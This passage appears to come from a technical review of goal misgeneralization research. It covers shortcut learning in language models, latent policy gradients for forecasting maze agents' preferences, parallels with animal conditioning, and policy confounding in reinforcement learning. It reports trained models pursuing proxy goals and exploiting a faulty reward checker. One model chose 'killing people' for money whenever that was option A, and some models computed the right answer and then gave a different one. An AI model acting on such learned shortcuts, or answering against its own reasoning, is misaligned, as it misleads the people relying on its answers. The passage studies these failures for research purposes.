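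Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. This fits an account based on relative extractability, because a more capable model finds the right answer more easily. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 82 per cent accuracy when trained with shuffled options, chose A 94 per cent of the time after the biased training. So neither size nor ability reliably predicts which models will take the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues did not measure how easily each model could extract the right answer, so their results do not directly test the account.

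Some of the models worked out the right answer and still chose A. One model correctly calculated that one juice box costs two dollars more than another (option D), then answered A. A language model that judged the reasoning flagged this mismatch in 66 per cent of answers from the model with 3 billion parameters. A stricter check of the numbers found it in 19 per cent.

The target is about as easy to extract as it can be when the models have just written it down, yet they ignored it. The order of training may explain why. Mishra and colleagues first trained the models to give only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. The models could have learned to choose A while the right answer was still hard to find, and then kept choosing it. If so, a forecaster has to measure extractability under the conditions in which the models first learn the task, as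 well as in the task's final form.

Results are also mixed for training with ready-made examples or preferences. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three such methods with spurious correlations of 10 and 90 per cent. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90 per cent, and no method was best in every case.

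### The advantage of a likely response

A language model trained with reinforcement learning can earn reward only for responses it produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the probability of a response before training strongly affects how easily the model can learn it. An extractability score measures how well a probe can read a cue from the model's representation of the prompt, so it doesn't include this probability.

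Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work out a simple case. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight that says how often the model uses it, and let training change only the weights. Suppose that two policies both earn the highest possible reward r*, that their weights are w₁ and w₂, and that the whole mixture earns R̄ on average. From their equations it follows that

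d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − R̄).

If the first policy starts with a larger weight, the right-hand side is positive and that policy's lead grows, even though the two policies are equally good. The lead grows more slowly as the average reward approaches the maximum. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, a maximum reward of 1 and an average of 0.5, the lead grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

This is a rival explanation of why an agent follows one of two equally rewarded rules rather than the other, but it could also be part of how salience works. A network that detects the dish more easily may begin to act on it sooner, and training would then reinforce that early tendency. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how easily the model can detect a cue while keeping the model's initial responses the same.

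In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) add a factor that arises because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, using a faulty checker that accepted one wrong answer as well as the right one on each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of the responses that the checker would accept. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5 per cent after training. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share after training was about 16 per cent, not clearly different from the start.

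This happens because each time the checker rejects an answer on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give that answer on other problems too, and each time the checker accepts it, the network becomes more likely to. The size of the effect depends on how often the network already gives that answer. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the answer no longer mattered. The experiment concerns mistakes in the reward, not cues in the prompt, so it doesn't contradict the results for GPT-2. But it shows that training can affect two equally rewarded responses differently, for reasons that a probe for cues wouldn't detect.

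### Is a cue that selects a behaviour a goal?

The mouse in the maze approaches the dish from different starting points and around different walls, so it makes sense to say that the mouse is pursuing the dish. The hyphen in GPT-2's prompt is instead a cue for whether to write positive or negative text. The model doesn't try to produce hyphens or get closer to them, and if anything in the experiment is a goal in the ordinary sense, it is the positive or negative text.

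Under Shah and colleagues' definition, "write positive text if the prompt starts with a hyphen" can still count as a goal, since the model's behaviour is consistent with performing that task well. It would be a proxy goal in the task where the number of spaces determines the reward. The GPT-2 experiment provides no evidence of a goal in Ngo and colleagues' stricter sense, which requires the model to predict outcomes. The experiment supports predictions about which condition a model will use to choose between behaviours, but predicting what an agent will try to reach requires evidence like that from the dish experiment.

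Choosing option A falls in between. Mishra and colleagues asked the model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose between making money by killing people and making it through honest work. After the biased training, it chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. The model evidently carried its preference for the first position over to a question unlike any in its training. But always giving the same letter takes no planning, so this might be a fixed habit, like always moving right in CoinRun.

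Barzdukas and colleagues built models in which a cue clearly selects between behaviours. They first taught a language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers questions correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses the same questions if it begins with "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. Initially, the model used each name about half the time.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on only the prompts marked A, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on prompts marked A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on prompts marked B, although the questions hadn't changed. When the researchers trained it on prompts marked B instead, it came to answer as Bob.

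Both markers are short, and the model could already tell them apart before reinforcement learning, so measuring their extractability wouldn't have revealed which policy would win. A forecaster would have needed to know how Alice and Bob respond to each marker and which prompts the training would use.

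## Can an agent's preferences be forecast from what it was trained on?

Barzdukas and colleagues could make the same model answer as Alice or as Bob by changing which prompts they trained it on. Brown and Young studied training history more systematically. They trained 298 maze agents on one goal, or on two in succession, and then tried to predict from the goals alone which objects each agent would go to. Their paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gives a working method for such predictions, but its salience values come from the behaviour of trained agents.

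### Twelve goals and 276 conflict tests

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid, and each square has a 0.2 probability of being a wall. The agent and the goal start in random open squares, so location doesn't predict the reward. The goal is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, for 12 possible goals. An agent trains with PPO on one goal, or on one goal and then another, keeping its network weights between the two stages. In some stages the maze also contains a distractor, a second object that brings no reward.

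An agent trained on a red cross without a distractor never sees any other object, so "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to red crosses" all earn the same reward. None of these is clearly the intended goal, so the study is more about which goal agents learn when several earn the same reward than about goal misgeneralization itself.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour, green, and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, that no agent had encountered in training. This gave four colours and six shapes, which combine into 24 objects and 276 pairs. They tested every agent on every pair and recorded an episode as "neither" if the agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

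They summarised the results with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. "Neither" takes part as a competitor with a score of zero, and an object with a negative score is one that the agent usually leaves alone. To check that the scores describe the agents well, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, not counting pairs in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

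An agent's choices are therefore consistent enough that 24 scores can summarize 276 comparisons. But the scores average over random maze layouts, so they would not show any effect of distance like the one Mini and colleagues found in the cheese-seeking mouse.

### Old preferences persist and hold back new ones

Some features influenced the agents much more than others. Among agents with a single training goal, crosses gained the most from being part of the goal and black gained the least.

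Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. To test whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared training histories that were identical except for one feature of the first goal. Agents that had encountered the feature only in their first goal valued it much more than agents that had never encountered it.

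An agent's existing preference could also keep it from forming a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents whose goals shared a feature.

The training curves suggest why. When the goal changes, an agent's reward usually drops and then recovers quickly. For some pairs of goals it doesn't drop, because the new goal has a feature that the agent already pursues. The agent then earns its reward from the start of the second stage, so it has little to gain from learning about the other feature.

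The order of the goals should therefore matter when they share a feature. Brown and Young found large order effects in those cases and no strong ones when the goals had nothing in common.

A network that has trained for a long time may also learn less well. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that overfit to their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later data, even though those data are good enough. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work attributes such failures to measurable changes in the network, such as dead neurons and growing weights, rather than to early overfitting.

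Brown and Young compared agents that had all trained on an earlier goal. Those whose earlier goal shared a feature with the new one learned less about the new feature. A general loss of the ability to learn doesn't explain this inhibition, because it would have affected both groups.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. It then simulates how training would change these ten numbers. An object's value to the agent is

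v = φ·Sw,

where φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, w is the list of latent variables, and S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. In the simplest case, S has entries only on its diagonal. Each feature then has its own salience, and its contribution to the object's value is its salience times its latent variable. Entries off the diagonal allow training on one feature to change the value of another.

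If the maze contains only one object, of value v, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). If it contains two objects, of values v₁ and v₂, the probabilities that the agent ends at the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

The simulated training adjusts w to maximise

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term grows as the agent reaches the goal more often. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p from reaching 1. A larger τ represents an agent that pursues its goals less reliably. The slope of J with respect to the goal's value v is p(1 − p)(1 − τv), which is positive when v is below 1/τ and negative when v is above it, so training moves v to 1/τ.

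Many settings of w give the goal that value, and together they form a plane (strictly, a hyperplane, since w has ten dimensions). Each step of the simulated training changes w in the direction Sᵀφ, which is perpendicular to this plane. Training to the end therefore projects w onto the plane, moving it to the nearest point:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Suppose that shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1, that 1/τ is 5, and that w starts at zero. An agent trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ has the entries 2 for cross and 1 for red, so its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5. The goal's value has to rise by 5. Dividing that rise by the squared length gives a multiplier of 1, so the latent variables become 2 for cross and 1 for red. Multiplying by salience again gives cross a value of 4 and red a value of 1, so an object that shares only the goal's shape is worth four times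 as much as one that shares only its colour.

The agent then trains on a blue cross, which is already worth 4. The value has to rise by only 1, and 1/5 = 0.2, so the latent variable for cross rises by 0.4 and the one for blue by 0.2.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of blue | Red cross | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
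| Blue cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Blue ends with a value of 0.2, but it would have reached 1 if the agent had trained on the blue cross from scratch. Red keeps its value of 1 because no red object appears in the second stage, so training never lowers it. The example reproduces the persistence, the strengthening of the shared feature and the inhibition of the new one.

Doubling the salience quadruples the value, because salience both speeds up the change in the latent variable and multiplies that variable when the agent values an object. Modest differences in salience can therefore produce lopsided preferences.

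After both stages in the example, the red cross is worth 5.8 and the blue cross 5. An agent that meets both should therefore prefer its old goal to the one it trained on last, a choice it never faced in the second stage.

Suppose the agent trains on a red cross, with a red diamond in the maze as a distractor. At the start, it is equally likely to end at the cross, at the diamond or nowhere. Training then raises the latent variable for cross four times as fast as the one for red, compared with twice as fast without the distractor, and lowers the one for diamond. The distractor acts like a counterexample for a classifier, because going to red things no longer earns the full reward.

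The same geometry appears in work on linear regression. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models that learn one task after another without access to earlier data. Training on each new task projects the model's weights onto the set of weights that fit that task. They measured forgetting as the error on earlier tasks. After one pass through two tasks, forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar.

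In the worked example, Evron and colleagues would count the change in the red cross's value from 5 to 5.8 as forgetting. Their results imply that alternating between compatible tasks many times reduces the error on both. For the two crosses, alternation would bring both values to 5, with red and blue each worth 0.56. If the model is right, a developer could remove most of the effect of task order by mixing the tasks or returning to them.

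### Overshadowing and blocking

Psychologists found similar effects in animals long before anyone looked for them in maze agents. In conditioning experiments, an animal learns that a cue such as a light or a tone comes before food or a shock. The standard model of this learning comes from Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, write the change in a cue's associative value in one trial as

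ΔV_X = α_X β (λ − ΣV),

where α_X is the salience of cue X, β depends on the outcome, λ is the most value that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total value of all the cues present. The cues share one error term, so they compete for a limited amount of value.

Latent policy gradients with a diagonal S has nearly the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's rule. A small training step changes a feature's value in proportion to its squared salience times (1/τ − v), so squared salience corresponds to α and 1/τ to λ. One difference is that the rate includes p(1 − p), which shrinks as the agent becomes more certain to reach the goal, whereas Rescorla and Wagner's rates stay fixed.

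Overshadowing occurs when a cue gains less value because a second cue accompanies it. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, explains that cues appearing together share the error, so each makes only part of the correction that a cue appearing alone would make. The split of 4 and 1 between cross and red is an example, in which the more salient cue receives the larger part.

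In blocking, earlier learning about one cue prevents or reduces learning about another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Kamin in which rats first learned that a noise came before a shock. Kamin then added a light to the noise. Because the noise already predicted the shock, the light added no information, and the rats learned nothing about it. Blue's value of 0.2 arises in the same way, but the blocking is incomplete because the first stage gave the cross only 4 of the 5 units and left 1 for the second stage to divide.

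Rescorla calls his own model "oversimplified, and even demonstrably incorrect in many ways". He singles out the assumption that cues that appear together undergo the same change, apart from differences in salience, because some of his later experiments contradicted it. Latent policy gradients also depends on this assumption.

Blocking has proved less dependable than textbooks suggest. Sosa and Treviño discuss 15 attempts by Maes and colleagues that failed to reproduce it. They also discuss Soto's reply that some of these attempts used tones to block lights, although rodents find tones more salient. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, likewise cites salience among the reasons for not counting the attempts as true failures to replicate. In simulations with *PALMS* (2026), a program for comparing models of conditioning, making the blocked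 cue more salient appeared to reduce blocking.

In latent policy gradients with a diagonal S, the salience of the new colour doesn't affect the proportion it loses. If blue had a salience of 2 in the worked example, it would gain 0.5 in the second stage, which is again one fifth of the 2.5 it would gain if trained from scratch. Training agents on a faint and a vivid version of the new colour would test this prediction.

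Rescorla and Wagner's model also predicts that a reward can lower a cue's value. When two cues that each fully predict food appear together, the animal expects more food than it gets, so one ordinary pellet reduces its response to both. Rescorla describes an experiment by Lattal and Nakajima in which rats behaved this way. To test this in the maze, the agent from the example would train on the red cross again in a third stage. The cross's value would have to fall from 5.8 to 5, and red's value would drop from 1 to 0.84 even though every red object had brought a reward. Brown and Young ran only two stages, so their data don't test this prediction.

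### Predictions for agents outside the fit

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value shared by all the latent variables. They simulated each agent's training, compared the predicted preferences with the observed ones, and adjusted these values to reduce the difference. They used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

The researchers compared the method with several alternatives. In the table, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities of ending at each object or at neither. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The held-out column reports predictions for a quarter of the training histories after fitting to the other three quarters, averaged over four such splits.

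| Model | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Values for pairs of features, diagonal S | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal S | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
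| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the others, which confirms that earlier goals have a lasting effect. Knowing which of two goals came first adds little, since the model that ignores the order is only 0.002 behind on held-out histories. Brown and Young acknowledge that order effects explain a small part of the variation and that their method may not fully capture them.

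Part of the reason may be that the average includes many cases where order can't matter, such as agents with only one stage. The gap widens to 0.017 when the models are fitted only to one-stage agents and then used to predict two-stage ones. When the fitting data include two-stage agents, the fitted value of S can perhaps make up for ignoring the order.

The two transfer tests are the strongest evidence for the method because they tested its predictions about a kind of training it had no examples of. In the first, it used salience values only from agents trained on one goal to predict how agents would behave after training on two, and its loss was about half the loss from assigning equal probabilities. It did even better in the second, which used agents that had never encountered a distractor to predict the effect of distractors.

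The predictions are useful but rough. When fitted to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs that weren't near-ties. Without the episodes that ended at neither object, the figure falls to 79.03 per cent, so part of the method's success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object. On average, the worst-predicted of the three outcomes was off by about 20 percentage points.

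Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Brown and Young fitted separate feature values to each agent's choices, which gives the lowest loss that any model with this assumption could reach on the full data. That loss was 0.125, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients and 0.092 for a fit with a separate value for every object. An agent may therefore value a red cross differently from the sum of its values for red and for crosses, though the per-object fit uses 7,152 numbers and probably captures some noise.

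### What the fitted saliency matrix contains

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training brings a goal's value to about 1.4, not 5. At that value, an agent reaches a lone goal in 81 per cent of episodes.

The single entries of S are hard to interpret, but the product SSᵀ works as a measure of similarity between features. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature, which corresponds to the squared salience in the worked example:

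| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Circle | 2.8 |
| Green | 2.8 |
| Black | 1.6 |
| Hollow diamond | 1.4 |

Crosses, rings and pluses are stronger than any colour, but red and blue are stronger than diamonds. With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross that has to choose between a blue cross and a red plus should go to the cross in 57 per cent of episodes and the plus in 12 per cent. An agent trained on a red diamond should go to the red plus in 48 per cent and a blue diamond in 23 per cent. These predictions match the behaviour of the two agents that Brown and Young contrast, but the fit used data from both agents.

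The fit also gives the size of the inhibition. The value of a red cross has to rise by 2.8 in an untrained agent but by only 1.5 in one already trained on a red diamond, so the second agent learns about half as much about crosses in that stage.

In the off-diagonal entries of S, circles and diamonds have a similarity of 1.3, so training on a diamond also makes circles more attractive. Crosses and rings have a similarity of −1.5, so training on one makes the other less attractive. Including these effects between features improves prediction, since restricting S to its diagonal raised the loss on held-out histories from 0.153 to 0.179.

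Brown and Young interpret the diagonal of SSᵀ as a set of learning rates. The evidence doesn't support this reading for green, circles or hollow diamonds, because no agent trained on them. The values for these features reflect only how agents treated them after learning about other features. A hollow diamond might be easy to learn if it were the goal.

### Salience inferred from choices

All the values in S are fitted salience, since nobody probed the network or measured the images before training. The fit isn't merely circular, because values fitted to one group of agents predicted the preferences of another. But both groups used the same kind of network and learned about the same colours and shapes in the same kind of maze. The held-out histories also recombine features already used in the fit.

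The method can therefore forecast the effect of a new sequence of familiar goals, but not of a new cue. If someone added a yellow star, S would have no entries for "yellow" or "star" until agents had made choices involving them. Existing entries might also become inaccurate if the environment changed, since repainting the black walls would probably make black objects easier to find. Filling in S without observing agents' choices would require tests that measure salience before training.

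Animal research has used both approaches. Sosa and Treviño explain that psychologists can estimate α by fitting learning curves to behaviour, much as Brown and Young estimate S. They also describe a study by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up or touched the bulb when a light came on. The researchers took these reactions as a sign of the light's salience.

The rats' interest faded when the light came on repeatedly without consequence, and it grew when food followed. Networks might change in a similar way, with a first training stage making the features of its goal easier to read from the representation. If so, salience would need to be measured again before each stage. Latent policy gradients keeps S fixed throughout training, so experience changes only w.

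Each of the 298 agents was also trained with only one seed. Brown and Young point out that their many related training histories partly make up for this, which is a good argument for averages over dozens of agents. But without repeated seeds, it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better model could remove. Some of it may come from differences between seeds, which no forecast based only on the list of goals could predict.

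The experiments cover one algorithm and one type of network in small mazes, with at most two stages. Every cue is a visible property of an object, and the experimenters chose which objects each maze contained. S has no entry for a corner of the maze or for a habit such as moving right, so the method doesn't yet apply to the agents that ran past the coin.

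## What changes when the agent's own behaviour produces its training data?

Brown and Young chose which objects each maze contained, and the agents could not change them. Researchers who study classifiers likewise fix in advance how reliably each cue indicates the label. But an agent's actions determine which places it sees and what it has done before it gets there. A cue can therefore become a reliable sign of reward simply because the agent has settled into a routine, so how well the cue predicts reward depends on the policy as well as the environment.

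### A correlation that the agent creates

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a small maze with an upper and a lower path leading from left to right. At the left end, the agent sees a green or purple signal. At the right end are a green goal and a purple goal. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour until it reaches a goal.

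Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes the upper path with probability p after a green signal and 1 − p after a purple one. The share of upper-path journeys that began with a green signal is then p/(p + (1 − p)) = p. An untrained agent picks a path at random, so p is 0.5 and its location carries no information about the signal. Several routes are equally short, so the agent can earn the full reward without changing p. But if it starts taking the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, p approaches 1, and its location indicates the right goal as reliably as the signal does. The agent can then forget the signal and still earn the full reward.

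The last column of the table counts bits as MDL does. It shows how many bits it takes to send the right goal for 1,000 journeys to someone who already knows p and which path the agent took each time.

| p | Journeys in which the path suggests the wrong goal | Bits for 1,000 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 469 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 81 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 11 |

In a supervised experiment, the share of counterexamples stays fixed, so one row of this table would describe all of training. In the maze, the share falls during training because the agent becomes more consistent. If a network needed counterexamples to make up at least 1 per cent of its training data to keep using the signal, it would have plenty at p = 0.9 and too few at p = 0.999.

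### Observing a location and putting the agent there

Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding. Their definition compares what happens when someone observes a variable with what happens when someone sets it. Let π be the policy, and let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the network takes into account, such as the location alone. The policy confounds Φ if, for some situation s and action a,

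R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of what comes next differ in the same way. The left-hand side is the reward in situations that the agent reaches by following π. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter puts the agent in that location and lets everything else, including the signal, take any possible value. Someone who observes a fully trained agent at the green goal can expect a reward of 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter puts the agent at the green goal, the reward may be 1 or −1.

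By this definition, the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner is not a case of policy confounding. The cheese is in the corner of the training maze whatever the mouse does, so the mouse gets the same reward whether it walks there or an experimenter puts it there. The maze generator produces the correlation between corner and cheese, and the mouse cannot change it. Keys and Chests is a mixed case, because a key leads to a reward only if the agent then opens a chest.

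Policy confounding can also make a cue useful even if the cue has nothing to do with the task. In another example from Suau and colleagues, the agent sees how many steps have passed. If it always takes the same route, it can infer its position from the step count, so it could choose every move from that count alone. Suau and colleagues connect this with earlier reports of game-playing agents that relied on a timer or on clouds in the background. Someone listing candidate cues from a description of the task would probably leave out the step count.

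### The right cue, learned and then dropped

Suau and colleagues tested whether their agents had forgotten the signal by putting them in a maze with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal after slipping, while one that goes by its location walks competently to the wrong goal.

One experiment compared PPO with DQN, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the return of each action and learns from a replay buffer. With PPO, the return in the icy maze rose along with the return in the ordinary maze, then fell once the agents had settled on particular paths. With DQN, the return in the icy maze stayed high long after the agents had found the best policy. Each result is an average over ten seeds.

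The pattern was the same in two other environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor before it opens a door at the other end, and the test starts the agent near the door without the key. In Diversion, an obstacle forces the agent out of its usual row. The Diversion agent sees everything it needs at every step, so memory can't be the only problem. The agent learns to ignore the part of the input that shows its row.

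DQN's success depended on the size of its replay buffer. Agents whose buffer held 10,000 experiences failed on the ice, while those whose buffer held 100,000 coped. The agents stopped taking random actions after 20,000 steps, so the smaller buffer had lost all of the varied experience from those actions by step 30,000, while the larger one would keep some of it until step 120,000. If this explains the difference, a larger buffer only postpones the problem. Agents with the smaller buffer also coped with the ice if they continued to take 10 per cent of their actions at random.

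Suau and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the icy maze and helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. A calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why. In a version of Key2Door with two actions, even an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2 per cent of the time when it stands in front of the door. If it makes the right move 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 99.9 per cent. Replacing a fifth of a perfect agent's moves with random ones would leave 90 per cent right, since half of the random moves are right anyway. The noise therefore hardly ever brings the agent to the door without the key, whereas in the maze with two paths, a random step can easily take the agent from one path to the other.

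Suau and colleagues also measured how much the signal influenced a PPO agent at each location. They swapped green for purple in the agent's record of past observations and checked how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference at the far end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal, so the agent had learned to use the right cue. By 30,000 steps the effect there had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared.

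A salience ranking from the start of training would miss this change, because the location doesn't yet indicate the right goal and researchers would have no reason to list it as a rival to the signal. A conflict test after 10,000 steps would be just as misleading, because it would show the agent following the signal.

Salience might still explain why the agent drops the signal instead of using both cues. When the two cues are equally predictive, the location may be easier to extract because it is in the current observation, while the signal is in an older one, but nobody has measured this. Suau and colleagues designed all three environments to bring out the problem, and they make no claim about how common it is in more realistic ones.

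### Why PPO failed although it uses advantages

PPO bases its updates on the advantage of an action, which is the action's return minus the critic's estimate. Suau shows that this subtraction should counteract policy confounding. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of action a in situation s, and let P be the share that this combination makes up of all the cases that look the same to the network. Then

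advantage = (1 − P)(Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where Q̃ is the average return of the other cases that look the same. The more routine a case becomes, the closer the factor 1 − P gets to zero.

The next table applies the formula to Key2Door for a network that uses only the location. The advantages are for moving right, towards the door, when the agent is in front of it.

| Probability of making the right move | Chance of having the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
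|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training used raw returns, moving right would always count as 1 with the key and 0 without it. A failure would produce no update, and the successes would keep strengthening the habit of moving right at that location. With advantages, one failure in the bottom row counts more than 150 times as much as one routine success.

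The subtraction doesn't change the average update over infinitely many samples, so any benefit comes from real batches being small. Consistent with this, larger batches helped agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the maze with two paths. In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the changed version, while agents trained on raw returns did badly in the changed one.

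The PPO agents in the earlier experiments also used advantages, but they still failed. Suau attributes this to the fact that most PPO programs normalize the advantages, usually by subtracting the mean of each batch and dividing by the standard deviation. When Suau compared training with and without normalization in Key2Door, the agents trained with it failed the test. The reason may be what happens in a batch without failures. All its advantages are tiny, so without normalization the policy hardly changes, and the agent keeps what it has learned about the key. Normalization enlarges these small differences to the usual size, so the batch keeps changing the policy even though it contains no evidence that the key matters.

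In the maze with two paths, the agents trained on advantages also kept using several of the equally short routes. Their location therefore never became a reliable sign of the signal's colour, so part of the benefit may come from more varied training data. Suau tested only three environments, all designed to bring out the problem, and claims only that advantages reduce it. Still, the comparison shows that two PPO agents that differ in a single setting can come to rely on different cues.

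### Mistakes that supply counterexamples

An agent that follows a false cue can produce evidence against it. When a mouse runs to the dish and the cheese is elsewhere, its training data then include an episode in which reaching the dish earned no reward.

Suppose the cheese is on the dish in 99 of 100 levels, and the critic has learned to detect only the dish, so it predicts a return of 0.99 in every level. Each success then has an advantage of 0.01 and each failure has an advantage of −0.99. Over 100 levels, the 99 small updates towards the dish and the one large update away from it cancel out. Once the network also detects where the cheese is, it can distinguish the two kinds of level. The successes then strengthen going to the dish when the cheese is on it, and the failures weaken going there when it isn't.

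According to *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), an agent corrects values that are too high by acting on them, but it corrects values that are too low only by exploring. A mouse that runs to the dish learns that the dish gives no reward, but not that the cheese does, because touching the dish ends the episode. As exploration declines, a PPO agent may go a long time without discovering the cheese in such a level.

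The agent's experience can't correct a proxy goal if no training level distinguishes that goal from the intended one. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse can run there a million times without producing a counterexample. Success also stops the agent from producing corrective data. In the maze with two paths, the agent learned to use the signal from its early mistakes. Once it stopped making mistakes, its data no longer showed why the signal mattered.

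The regret-based methods from the dish experiment address this by searching for levels in which the agent still does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version of such training, which minimises the highest average regret that any choice of levels could produce. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its average return after training is within ε of the optimum, however common distinguishing levels then are. The proof assumes that training can include the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The algorithms they tested only approximate the ideal, and the resulting agents sometimes still pursued the proxy.

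### Learners that cannot make their own mistakes

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much agents depend on learning from their own mistakes. An active agent used a version of DQN to learn an Atari game from its own play. A passive agent with the same architecture, but different initial weights, learned from the same batches in the same order and never chose an action during training. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

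In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made two identical copies of a trained agent. One copy stopped learning and kept playing, and the other learned from the first one's games. Although the second copy started out equally good, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The researchers favour the explanation that the network has to estimate the value of actions that rarely occur in the data. Some of the estimates are too high, and a passive agent never tries those actions, so these errors go uncorrected. When an agent's own experience made up 10 to 20 per cent of the data, the gap became much smaller, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

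*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness across 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Passive agents generally caught up with active ones when they could add about 10 per cent of their own experience. An average of 5.67 per cent was enough when they could collect more only after the model's errors had become unusually large.

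Chen and colleagues also trained passive agents on only the second half of the active agent's experience, when the active agent was close to expert. These passive agents did even worse. Expert data, like data from an agent that has settled on one path for each signal, contain few of the situations that would show which cue matters. This also helps to explain why old data helped DQN on the ice but passive agents did so badly. DQN's large buffer contained the agent's own early exploration and mistakes.

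Chen and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on the same data from different initial weights usually perform about equally well. But the passive agents did not perform as well as the active ones, because once they acted for themselves, they reached situations that the data did not cover. Ostrovski and colleagues note that an agent's learned policy creates its own test distribution, whereas in supervised learning that distribution is given.

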